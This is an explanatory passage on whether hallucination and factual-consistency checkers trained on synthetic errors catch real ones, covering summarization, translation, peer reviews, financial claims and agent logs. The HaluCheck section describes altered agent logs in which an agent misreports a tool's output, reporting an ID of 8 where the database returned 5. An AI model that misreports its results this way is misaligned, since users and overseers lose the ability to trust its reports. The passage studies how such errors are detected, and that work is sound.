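Training on the 2,000 human-labelled XSum summaries gave much better results on XSum than training on either synthetic dataset. The whole-claim checker scored 65.6 and the link checker 78.7.

The link checker gained from knowing which words the annotators had marked. Goyal and Durrett also trained a version that saw only one label per summary. If the summary is consistent, every link must be supported. If it is inconsistent, at least one link that doesn't occur in the article must be unsupported. With p₁ to pₘ as the checker's probabilities that these new links are supported, training on an inconsistent summary increases

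1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

If two new links have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, this is 0.28, and lowering either probability raises it. The label therefore doesn't identify which link is wrong. This version scored 70.9, so the marked words improved the score by about eight points.

The training and test summaries came from the same sources, which might have made the test easy. But when Goyal and Durrett left all the tested system's summaries out of the training data, the results hardly changed, and for three of the four systems they improved slightly. This is still a fairly easy test, because the checker had seen other systems' summaries of the same articles, with their errors marked.

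Human labels from XSum were of little use for checking CNN/DailyMail summaries. The best checker trained on them scored 55.9, compared with 76.7 for one trained on artificial errors made with FactCC's rules. Matching the type of text mattered more here than using real errors.

The link checker was good enough to improve a summarizer on XSum. Goyal and Durrett used it to mark unsupported words in the reference summaries, then trained BART to ignore those words. Human judges rated 46.5% of BART's summaries correct on average, up from 37.4%.

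### Errors that the rules cannot produce

FactCC's swap rules can't add information from outside the article, but real summarizers do. *A Close Examination of Factual Correctness Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*, a Stanford student project by Zhang, includes a summary of an article about Kevin Patrick Dawes, who was abducted in Syria. The summary calls the victim "the US president of the United Arab Emirates", but the article mentions neither a US president nor that country.

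The rules also alter one sentence at a time, so they can't reproduce the errors a summarizer makes when it merges sentences badly. In the bridge article, such a merger could produce "Westbrook's Mill Street bridge would cost $20 million", which combines the bridge in the first sentence with the price of a new bridge in the third. No single swap gives this result, because the third sentence contains no name to replace. In a real example from Kryściński and colleagues, the article says that police arrested Nyia Parler, the mother of a quadriplegic man who had been left in the woods, but the summary calls Parler the quadriplegic man.

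Some errors involve more than one sentence of the summary. For example, if the first sentence is about Reed and the second begins with "She", meaning Alvarez, each may be correct by itself, but together they suggest that "She" is Reed. FactCC checks summary sentences one at a time, so it would miss this error even with better training data.

Kryściński and colleagues found that most of their checker's mistakes involved common-sense errors by the summarizers. People spot these errors easily, but the researchers could not see how to write rules to generate them. They had found earlier that such errors were less common than wrong names and numbers. The two findings are compatible because a checker trained on wrong names and numbers will catch more of those, so other errors will make up a larger share of the ones it misses. The researchers suggested that future work add common-sense errors and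 claims based on several sentences.

### Differences in wording

FactCC's correct claims also stay closer to the article's wording than many real summaries do. Zhang tested FactCCX, the version of FactCC that marks errors, on four sets of claims. For two of them, Zhang applied FactCC's rules to sentences from reference summaries instead of articles. The overlap column gives a ROUGE score for how much of a claim's wording appears in the article.

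| Claims | Errors | Overlap | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNN/DailyMail article sentences | Made by rule | 75.4 | 97.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail reference summaries | Made by rule | 39.7 | 73.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail summarizer output | Natural | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| XSum reference summaries | Made by rule | 22.7 | 66.4 |

The second row has the same kinds of error that FactCCX was trained on but different wording. The third has natural errors but about as much overlap as the training data. Accuracy fell by about 24 points in both cases. Making the errors more realistic would solve only part of the problem, because the consistent claims also need to look like real summaries. The XSum score is probably too low, because the test counts unaltered reference summaries as consistent, and Zhang found unsupported facts in about 30% of those examined.

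### Copying as a shortcut

In FactCC's training data, an exact copy of an article sentence is always labelled consistent. Copying is a reasonable clue to consistency, since a summarizer that copies whole sentences makes few errors. But a checker that relies on copying will accept a long copied passage with one wrong detail and reject a correct summary in new words.

Zhang found that FactCCX was over 90% accurate on real summary sentences with the most overlap and about 70% accurate on those with the least. But a model that Utama and colleagues trained on FactCC's examples scored close to 50%, no better than guessing, on a group of sentences with very high overlap. The results are compatible because the two studies used different measures. Zhang used plain accuracy, which hides missed errors when most sentences are consistent, while Utama and colleagues used balanced accuracy. Most of their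 model's mistakes on this group were errors that it accepted as consistent.

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, measured copying by the average length of the passages that a summary takes from its article. On CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems, FactCC's scores correlated more strongly with copying (0.59) than with human ratings (0.36). Some correlation with copying is legitimate, because copied text is usually consistent. But human ratings had a correlation of just under 0.4 with copying, and a perfect checker would match that. FactCC therefore relied too much on copying, as did Goyal and Durrett's link checker, whose scores had a correlation of 0.76 with it.

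This matters most when comparing good summarizers. Durmus and colleagues tested how often each measure identified which of two systems people had rated more consistent. They then repeated the test with only the systems that reworded a lot and still had high ratings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Measure | All pairs | Pairs of good, rewording systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of copying | 81.0% | 40.5% |
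| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| FactCC's data, ELECTRA model | 77.9% | 27.7% |
| The same, trained to ignore copying | 85.3% | 59.2% |

The checker in the last row was trained on the same synthetic examples as the one above it. Durmus and colleagues added a second predictor that estimates the amount of copying from the checker's internal representation of the text. During training, they reversed this predictor's learning signal to push the checker to remove that information. The checker's correlation with copying fell to 0.28, so the shortcut was not an inevitable result of synthetic data. But 59.2% is only modestly better than guessing, and the last column compares only some of the 16 systems.

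### Whether back-translation gives the label away

Zhang also suspected that FactCCX had learned to score machine-translated text lower for its slightly unnatural style. For each reference sentence, Zhang used FactCCX to rank ten versions: the original, its back-translation and four altered forms of each. The original ranked about second on average and the back-translation about third, although both are correct. Altered back-translations also ranked below altered originals with the same kind of error.

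But FactCC's program alters the back-translations as well as the original sentences. Of the ten claims about the bridge, five are in the original wording and five are back-translated, and one in each group is consistent. Translated style therefore doesn't predict the label, unless the unexplained step that made the two labels nearly equal in number removed more altered claims from one group than from the other.

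A preference for copied words would produce the same ranking, because an original sentence with one swapped name shares more words with its source than a back-translation with a swapped name does. Zhang's result is therefore better evidence of the copying shortcut than of a bias against translated text.

FactCC's claims contain other clues to their labels, as Utama and colleagues showed with their classifier that never saw the documents. That classifier, a pretrained language model, was right 82% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing. A simpler one that used only which words a claim contained, ignoring their order, reached 60%, and one that read the words in order reached 68%. Only the pretrained model had learned from ordinary text what people normally write, which suggests that the main clue is that many false claims are odd, as in "Mayor Westbrook", rather than that particular words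 mark them as false.

### The same dispute in machine translation

In machine translation, Zhou and colleagues trained their word-level detector on sentences that BART had damaged and refilled, and it did fairly well on output from two systems. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, objected that such work studied settings in which hallucinations are unusually common. They trained a German-to-English system on clean data, had it translate about 1.3 million sentences and looked for the rare failures.

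They counted a translation as hallucinated only if it was detached from its source, for example because it repeated itself or changed the subject. Getting a name wrong didn't count. In one hallucination, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." Professional translators labelled 3,415 suspicious translations, 294 as hallucinations, 1,073 as lesser errors and 2,048 as correct.

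The detector trained on synthetic errors was among the worst of those tested. Its low hit rate was partly inevitable, because each method flagged about 5,000 of the 1.3 million translations, and if 0.2% were hallucinated, which is at the low end of earlier estimates, there were only about 2,600 to find. But other methods did much better with the same number of flags. The narrow definition of hallucination doesn't explain the result either, because most of the translations the detector flagged had no error of any kind.

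The best method that needed no reference translation was also the simplest, and required no training data. It uses the translation system's own confidence:

(1/L) × Σ log P(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁, x),

where x is the source sentence, y₁ to y_L are the words of the translation, and P is the probability that the system gave each word. Guerreiro and colleagues argue that the synthetic errors were too mild. The detector had seen fluent sentences with a few replaced words, so it was likely to flag synonyms and had no experience of a translation about something else entirely.

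Obeysekara and Jayatilleke responded to this criticism in their Sinhala study by basing their synthetic errors on categories from the earlier research and including heavily rewritten sentences. On their test set, the trained detector ranked a hallucinated translation above a correct one 97% of the time, while ranking by a translation model's confidence did so 88% of the time. Guerreiro and colleagues had found the opposite order, but in the Sinhala study the same program produced both the training errors and the test errors.

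On real output from eight translation systems, the detector flagged between 51 and 433 of each system's 1,485 translations. The two systems with the most flags were also among the least confident in their own output, which is weak evidence that the flags identify real errors. Nobody has labelled those translations, so the number of correct flags is unknown. The study therefore doesn't answer the objection that such detectors fail on natural errors.

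Another way to get realistic errors may be to set up conditions that provoke a model into making them. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added particular kinds of noise to a translation system's training data, and the system then produced unrelated or repetitive translations. Belikova and Rykov call data made this way "semi-natural" and warn that it contains too many of the errors that the chosen conditions favour.

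### Redesigning the rules

Supporters of synthetic data reply that a poor match is a reason to write better rules, as Utama and colleagues did with Falsesum. They trained T5 to fill gaps with wrong phrases. They also removed adjectives and adverbs from 10% of the correct phrases it was given in training, so that it learned to supply its own. This produces noun-phrase errors that FactCC's rules don't cover, such as a wrong description of a minister.

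*CLIFF* (2021) describes false summaries made for training summarizers rather than checkers. It justifies entity swaps by noting that over 55% of the intrinsic errors in its annotated summaries contain a name. This is weaker support than it seems, because an error can contain a name without the name being wrong, as with the Delaware boys. *CLIFF* also uses a language model to fill in masked names. In one example, the model changes the place where an owl was found from Flintshire to "a field in South Yorkshire", an addition that a swap within the article might never produce.

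*Masked Summarization to Generate Factually Inconsistent Summaries for Improved Factual Consistency Checking* (2022) uses a summarizer to generate the errors. It hides important information in both the article and the reference summary, then has the summarizer fill in what is missing. The results fit the article's subject, whereas earlier replacement methods often produced unnatural or irrelevant claims. But the summarizer may fill in the missing information correctly, and the paper acknowledges that the earlier methods' claims were more reliably false.

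Recent benchmarks use longer lists of error types. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) bases its alterations on "observed hallucination patterns" and includes errors that AI agents make over several turns of a conversation. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) insert errors into human-written peer reviews of scientific papers. They began with nine general categories from earlier work and had several language models divide these into subtypes. Experts then reviewed 434 pairs of subtypes that seemed to overlap, and the final scheme has 265 categories. A detector trained only on these errors found every hallucination that experts had marked in a set of authentic reviews. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the detector flagged correct text.

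A long list of error types doesn't guarantee a realistic mixture. The categories in *HalluPeer* came from earlier schemes and language models' suggestions, not from counting errors in real reviews. Even rules based on real errors can be out of date or wrong for another kind of text. Kryściński and colleagues designed their rules after studying CNN/DailyMail summarizers, and those rules failed on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, Goyal and Durrett found that newer summarizers added outside information even less often than the ones in their sample. A developer who wants synthetic errors to match a particular system therefore has to look at that system's output. This need not take much work, since Goyal and Durrett inspected only about 150 real summaries.

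## Whether checkers trained on synthetic errors catch real ones

Goyal and Durrett's checkers were right about nearly all synthetic XSum examples but did little better than guessing on real summaries. Language models and synthetic data have improved since 2021, so newer checkers might do better.

To test fairly whether a checker trained on synthetic errors catches real ones, researchers have to run it on text that a model or a person wrote in ordinary use. People who have not seen the checker's output have to label that text. Researchers also need to test the same model without the synthetic training, or they can't tell what the training added. Errors should be as common in the test set as in practice, because their frequency affects what share of the checker's flags are right.

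Few studies do all of this. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) surveys models for tasks such as sorting patients' messages by urgency. Most of the studies it covers tested their models only on more synthetic text.

### Where a benchmark's errors come from

Belikova and Rykov divide benchmarks into natural, semi-natural and synthetic ones. For a natural benchmark, such as RAGTruth, researchers collect what models write in the intended task and then look for errors. For a semi-natural one, the model still makes the errors itself, but researchers set up conditions that make errors likely, for example by withholding the passage needed to answer a question or choosing user requests that models tend to get wrong. For a synthetic one, researchers insert the errors or have a model write them on purpose. Belikova and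 Rykov warn that a checker that scores well on synthetic errors may not do as well on natural ones, because synthetic errors may bear traces of how they were made.

You can't always tell from a benchmark's name whether its errors are synthetic or real. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic, but it also has a section of ordinary model responses. That was the only section where HAD lost to GPT-4o.

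### HaluCheck: training on altered text and agent logs

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* introduces HaluCheck, a benchmark of 42,980 pairs in English and Chinese, each containing a correct text and an altered version of it. In one part, language models changed names, numbers and details in Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. In the other, they changed one step in an AI agent's log and adjusted the later steps to fit. For instance, a database returns an author's ID as 5, but in the altered log the agent reports it as 8.

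HaluCheck trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on three sets: Chinese text, English text and English agent logs. Each set had 2,500 correct examples and 2,500 altered ones. The trained models did better on HaluCheck's own test data, but results on outside data were mixed.

| Kind of text | Outside test | Source of the errors | Effect of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese text | C-Faith, 2,000 answers | False answers supplied with the dataset | Better |
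| English text | HaluEval, 2,000 answers | A language model told to write false answers | Worse |
| Agent logs | AgentHallu, 693 logs | Agents' own mistakes | Worse |

Only the last row tests whether training on synthetic errors helps with natural ones. The researchers replaced HaluEval's original false answers with new ones written by a language model, so the drop on HaluEval is a failure to transfer from one set of synthetic errors to another.

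HaluCheck's text part also differs from consistency checking because the model gets no source document and has to judge from memory whether a passage is true. Five thousand examples can't teach it the facts behind unrelated test passages, so the researchers conclude that it learned to recognize patterns typical of hallucinations. Those patterns may include odd wording. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. In English, the altered texts averaged 12.14 and the correct ones 11.05, a difference of about 10%. In Chinese, the figures were nearly equal, at 16.74 and 16.67. If the English models learned to spot slightly unusual wording, that would help on HaluCheck but not necessarily on HaluEval. The Chinese data contained much less of this clue, and the Chinese results did carry over. Two languages are too few to establish that wording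 explains the difference, but this explanation fits the label clues in FactCC's and Falsesum's data.

### Scores that correlate until someone trains on the errors

The same paper has evidence in favour of synthetic benchmarks. The researchers tested 14 language models, none of them trained on HaluCheck, on HaluCheck's synthetic errors and on separate sets of natural errors. Across the 14 models, accuracy on the two kinds of error correlated at 0.87 for Chinese text and 0.95 for English text. For English agent logs the correlation was only 0.17, which is not statistically significant.

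The result for agents is weak partly because 13 of the 14 models scored within seven points of each other on HaluCheck's English agent logs, which left little difference between them to reproduce. When the researchers compared F1 instead of accuracy, the correlation was 0.69. The strong result for English text is also less certain than it looks, because some of its "natural" errors come from FAVA, a dataset whose benchmark Belikova and Rykov class as synthetic.

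These correlations are for models that had not been trained on HaluCheck's errors. After training, scores on agent logs rose on HaluCheck but fell on AgentHallu. A synthetic benchmark can therefore rank models sensibly when they haven't been trained on its kind of error, but mislead a developer whose checker has.

### Genuine errors in peer reviews

The HalluPeer study of peer reviews comes closer to the fair test. Lin and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to insert errors into reviews, then trained detectors to tell the altered reviews from the originals. They first checked whether a detector had merely learned Qwen's style by having two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, insert errors into new test reviews under the same instructions. The detector's F1 for whole reviews changed by no more than two points.

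This rules out heavy dependence on patterns specific to one model, but not on patterns that all three models share. Every altered review is a human-written text in which a language model has rewritten a sentence, so a detector could learn to recognise the change of author. Authentic reviews don't have this clue. Two experts read 1,161 of them from NeurIPS 2024 alongside the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found hallucinations in 20. Errors in such reviews are typically small. For example, a reviewer in a separate sample asked why a threshold was 0.5 when the paper sets it at 0.2.

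Lin and colleagues trained their detectors only on altered reviews from another conference, ICLR 2024. They also tested untrained models that had only a prompt. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Detector | Errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Flags that were right | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 17 | 3 | 85% | 92.4 |
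| Qwen3-32B, trained | 20 | 252 | 7% | 89.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 20 | 376 | 5% | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 19 | 337 | 5% | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 16 | 264 | 6% | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 14 | 388 | 3% | 68.0 |

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 23% of the reviews and found all 20 errors, whereas flagging that many at random would have found about five. For both Qwen models, training also reduced false alarms while raising the number of errors found, which changing the cutoff alone can't do. This is good evidence that a detector can learn something about real errors from synthetic ones.

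The trained checker found all 20 errors, but this is weak evidence of how much it learned. A perfect score on 20 errors is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 83%, and the untrained Qwen3-32B had already found 19. Training also helped less on authentic reviews than on synthetic ones from the same conference. Accuracy on the synthetic reviews rose 23 points, from 63% to 86%, while balanced accuracy on the authentic ones rose about six, from 82.7% to 89.0%.

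The untrained model also found 95% of the genuine errors but only 61% of the inserted ones. The genuine errors in this test may be easier to find, since the test includes only those that two human readers noticed.

### Rare errors and false alarms

The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 reviews, of which 252 were fine. Its false-positive rate of 22.1% doesn't sound disastrous, but it applies to 1,141 sound reviews, while the detection rate applies to only 20 faulty ones. Let π be the share of texts with an error, r the share of those that the checker catches, and a the share of sound texts that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

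precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a).

For these reviews, the rate is 20/272, or 7.4%. Lin and colleagues found a similar rate in a second sample. They ran a trained detector on 13,803 reviews and inspected 200 of the cases it flagged, of which 11 (5.5%) were genuine. Some of the false alarms occurred where reviewers had accurately repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper.

On altered NeurIPS reviews, about half of which contained an error, 87% of the detector's flags were right, compared with 7.4% on real reviews. Most of this drop occurred because errors were much rarer in the real reviews, appearing in only 1.7% of them. The synthetic scores imply a false-positive rate of about 13%, which at that error rate would reduce precision to roughly 10%.

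The rest comes from the higher false-positive rate on authentic reviews. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues altered only reviews that agreed with the summary written by the senior reviewer in charge of the paper, so the synthetic set contains few eccentric reviews.

The next table shows how the first two detectors in the list would perform at other error rates if they caught the same share of errors and wrongly flagged the same share of sound texts. The two middle rates are the lowest and highest that the company Vectara measured in October 2026 for summaries by the newest models from four leading developers, as reported in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

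| Texts with an error | Trained Qwen3-32B: flags that are right | Claude Opus 4.7: flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 19.2% | 52% | 99% |
| 6.5% | 24% | 96% |
| 1.7% | 7% | 85% |

The precision in Claude's column is based on only three false alarms, so the true value could be noticeably lower. Still, the false-positive rate matters most when errors are rare.

Balanced training data also makes the cutoff too low for collections where errors are rare. Suppose a checker's probabilities are accurate for a mixture in which half the texts contain an error. In a collection where the share is π, its odds should be multiplied by π/(1 − π), which is 20/1,141 for the authentic reviews. A text it rates at 50% then has a 1.7% chance of containing an error, and a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the rating is above 98.3%. A developer can raise the cutoff without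 retraining, but has to know roughly how common errors are, and a higher cutoff misses more of them. Lin and colleagues report results at only one cutoff.

A checker with higher balanced accuracy can still give a human reviewer more false alarms for each error found, because balanced accuracy doesn't account for how common errors are. Hobbs and Hinson's product combines the answers of three language models. On the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, where 7.8% of the claims are unsupported, it has a balanced accuracy of 87.8, compared with 85.8 for one of the three models alone, but it rejects twice as many supported claims. By Hobbs and Hinson's figures, about 34% of the product's flags are right, compared with 48% of the single model's.

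### Financial claims

In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) adapted a checker that could already do the general task. They took numerical claims from financial documents and made unsupported examples mostly by altering the document. One program deleted the evidence for a claim, another changed a figure slightly, a third assigned a figure to the wrong year or company, and a fourth inserted a contradictory detail. They also made supported examples by paraphrasing claims and shortening documents. Two language models checked every label, and the researchers kept only the examples on which both agreed.

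They then trained the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 14,304 of these examples.

| Test data | F1 before | F1 after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FISCAL's own synthetic examples | 67.3 | 86.4 | 71.7 | 86.7 |
| FinDVer | 59.7 | 70.5 | 69.2 | 75.6 |
| Fin-Fact | 53.1 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 62.6 |

Training helped on both outside datasets, FinDVer and Fin-Fact, but by much less than the 19-point gain on FISCAL's own test. Sharma and colleagues present the two datasets as tests on outside data, not as collections of natural hallucinations, so the results are evidence about transfer in general. The smaller gains are still a better guide to what a user can expect than the gain on FISCAL's own test.

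The Fin-Fact result is weaker than it looks in the table. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that 61% to 63% of the examples are positive. Labelling every example positive would therefore be about as accurate as using the trained checker, and would give an F1 of about 0.76. The checker had learned something, since 87% of its positive answers were right, but it recognized only 47% of the positive examples. If "positive" means supported, as it does in the training labels, the checker rejected more than half of the claims it should have accepted.

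Sharma and colleagues also removed each of their programs in turn. Removing the paraphrases lowered F1 the most, from 86.4 to 66.9, while removing the examples with deleted evidence made almost no difference. They ran these comparisons only on the synthetic test, whose examples came from the same programs, so the ranking doesn't show which kinds of example help with claims from other sources.

### Why the results conflict

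Training on HaluCheck's synthetic errors made models worse at finding natural errors in agent logs. But training on synthetic errors made models better at finding natural errors in peer reviews, and it had earlier helped MiniCheck find the errors in LLM-AggreFact, which are mostly natural.

The most likely explanation is how much the test text differed from the training text. Lin and colleagues trained on reviews from one machine learning conference and tested on reviews from another, so little changed except the source of the errors. HaluCheck's agent logs come from five existing collections, with long logs limited to 8,192 tokens, while AgentHallu is a separate benchmark with its own tasks. The models may have failed because the logs were unlike those they were trained on, not because the errors were natural. The drop on HaluEval also suggests this, since its errors were synthetic too.

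Inserting synthetic errors into correct AgentHallu logs could separate the two causes. If the trained models found these errors but missed the agents' own mistakes, the cause would be the difference between synthetic and real errors. If they missed both, the cause would be the logs. None of these studies includes such a test.

Model size probably isn't the main reason, since the trained Qwen2.5-7B was smaller than either HaluCheck model and still improved on authentic reviews. The labels may have contributed. The HaluCheck researchers inspected samples by hand and found that 92% of the alterations in English agent logs were valid, compared with 98% in English text.

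Training a checker on more detailed labels evidently doesn't guarantee that it will improve on outside benchmarks. In InFi-Check, Bai and colleagues' checker improved on such benchmarks when it learned to classify and explain each error, but not when it learned only two labels. HaluCheck's models also learned to mark errors and suggest corrections, but they got worse on two of three outside tests.

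### Trained checkers beside current general models

HaluCheck's results for 14 language models not trained as checkers don't suggest that general models have solved factual consistency checking, though they have improved so much that a specialized checker may no longer be worth training. The table gives results for six of the 14. Guessing scores 50, and a model gets half a point for answering "uncertain".

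| Model | English text | English agent logs | Chinese agent logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 72.3 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5 | 72.1 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 65.8 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.5 | 70.6 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 66.6 | 54.9 |

The text column mainly measures recall of facts about the world. The agent columns are closer to consistency checking, because the model has to compare each step with the user's request and the tools' results. The best models had only a small lead in the English agent column, and all but one of the 14 models scored below 55 in the Chinese one. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and the errors are synthetic, so the scores are at best a rough guide to how well today's models perform on real logs.

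The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard is more relevant for claims checked against a document, because people labelled its claims and most of the claims came from real systems. Hobbs and Hinson list its top systems as of 15 November 2026. The top five score between 78.5 and 79.5, and all are "decision models", a type that several companies released in 2026. A decision model answers any question by picking from a fixed list of answers and giving a probability, without writing text. The leader, nimble-v4-max, comes from Bespoke Labs, whose MiniCheck topped the leaderboard in 2024 with 77.4. Hobbs and Hinson don't report what data the decision models were trained on, so the ranking is no evidence for or against training on synthetic examples.

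Two points is little progress for two years, especially as Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels in these datasets. A version of FactCG, a small checker trained on synthetic data, still beats the leaderboard's six best systems on one part of the benchmark, summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. It scores 70.1, and they score between 63.9 and 67.8. That part has only 57 unsupported claims, so the lead could be due to chance.

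Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed general frontier model on a sample of 2,992 claims drawn equally from each dataset. Models A and B are the commercial decision models in their product.

| System | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |
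| GauntletScore, combining all three | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |

The averages are nearly equal, but the general model catches far more of the unsupported claims and also rejects more of the supported ones. Hobbs and Hinson own the company that sells GauntletScore, but they acknowledge that the product's lead over the general model is not statistically significant.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) found the same pattern in a second comparison, which tested GPT-6 Astra and the decision model Jev on 495 LLM-AggreFact claims. Balanced accuracy was 73.8 for Astra and 73.3 for Jev. Astra accepted 14.1% of the unsupported claims and Jev accepted 23.2%, but Jev was right on seven more claims overall, so Astra must have wrongly rejected 25 more supported claims than Jev. Astra may do better with a different prompt, since this one forbade written reasoning and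 the model used no hidden reasoning on most claims. With more reasoning effort, it scored 74.1.

General models are not always stricter than trained checkers. On authentic peer reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 raised only three false alarms. On HalluPeer's synthetic reviews, by contrast, GPT-5.2 caught 89% of the altered reviews but flagged so many sound ones that its accuracy was 58%. Reviews are full of opinions, and a model has to decide whether a harsh judgement counts as an unsupported claim. The prompt and the kind of text may affect that decision as much as the model does.

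Cost remains the strongest argument for a small checker. Checking a thousand claims costs an estimated $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra and about 5 cents with Jev, a 187-fold difference, according to do Rosario and Atef. A specialized checker now has to compete with cheap decision models as well as large general ones. Although do Rosario and Atef also ran the original MiniCheck on their claims, they left it out of the comparison because its low scores may have come from a fault in their set-up.

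A cheap checker can also select which texts to send to an expensive model. Do Rosario and Atef kept Jev's answer when its confidence was high and sent the other claims to Astra. This scored 74.1 at about a third of Astra's cost, but sending Astra the same share of claims, chosen at random, scored just as well. In their sample, 40% of the claims were unsupported.

Screening should help more when errors are rare. The trained Qwen3-32B flagged 272 of the 1,161 authentic peer reviews, including all 20 with an error. If Claude Opus 4.7 had read only those 272 and given the same verdicts as it did on the full set, it would have read 77% fewer reviews and still found the same 17 errors, with at most three false alarms. A random sample of 272 reviews would have contained about five of the 20 with an error.
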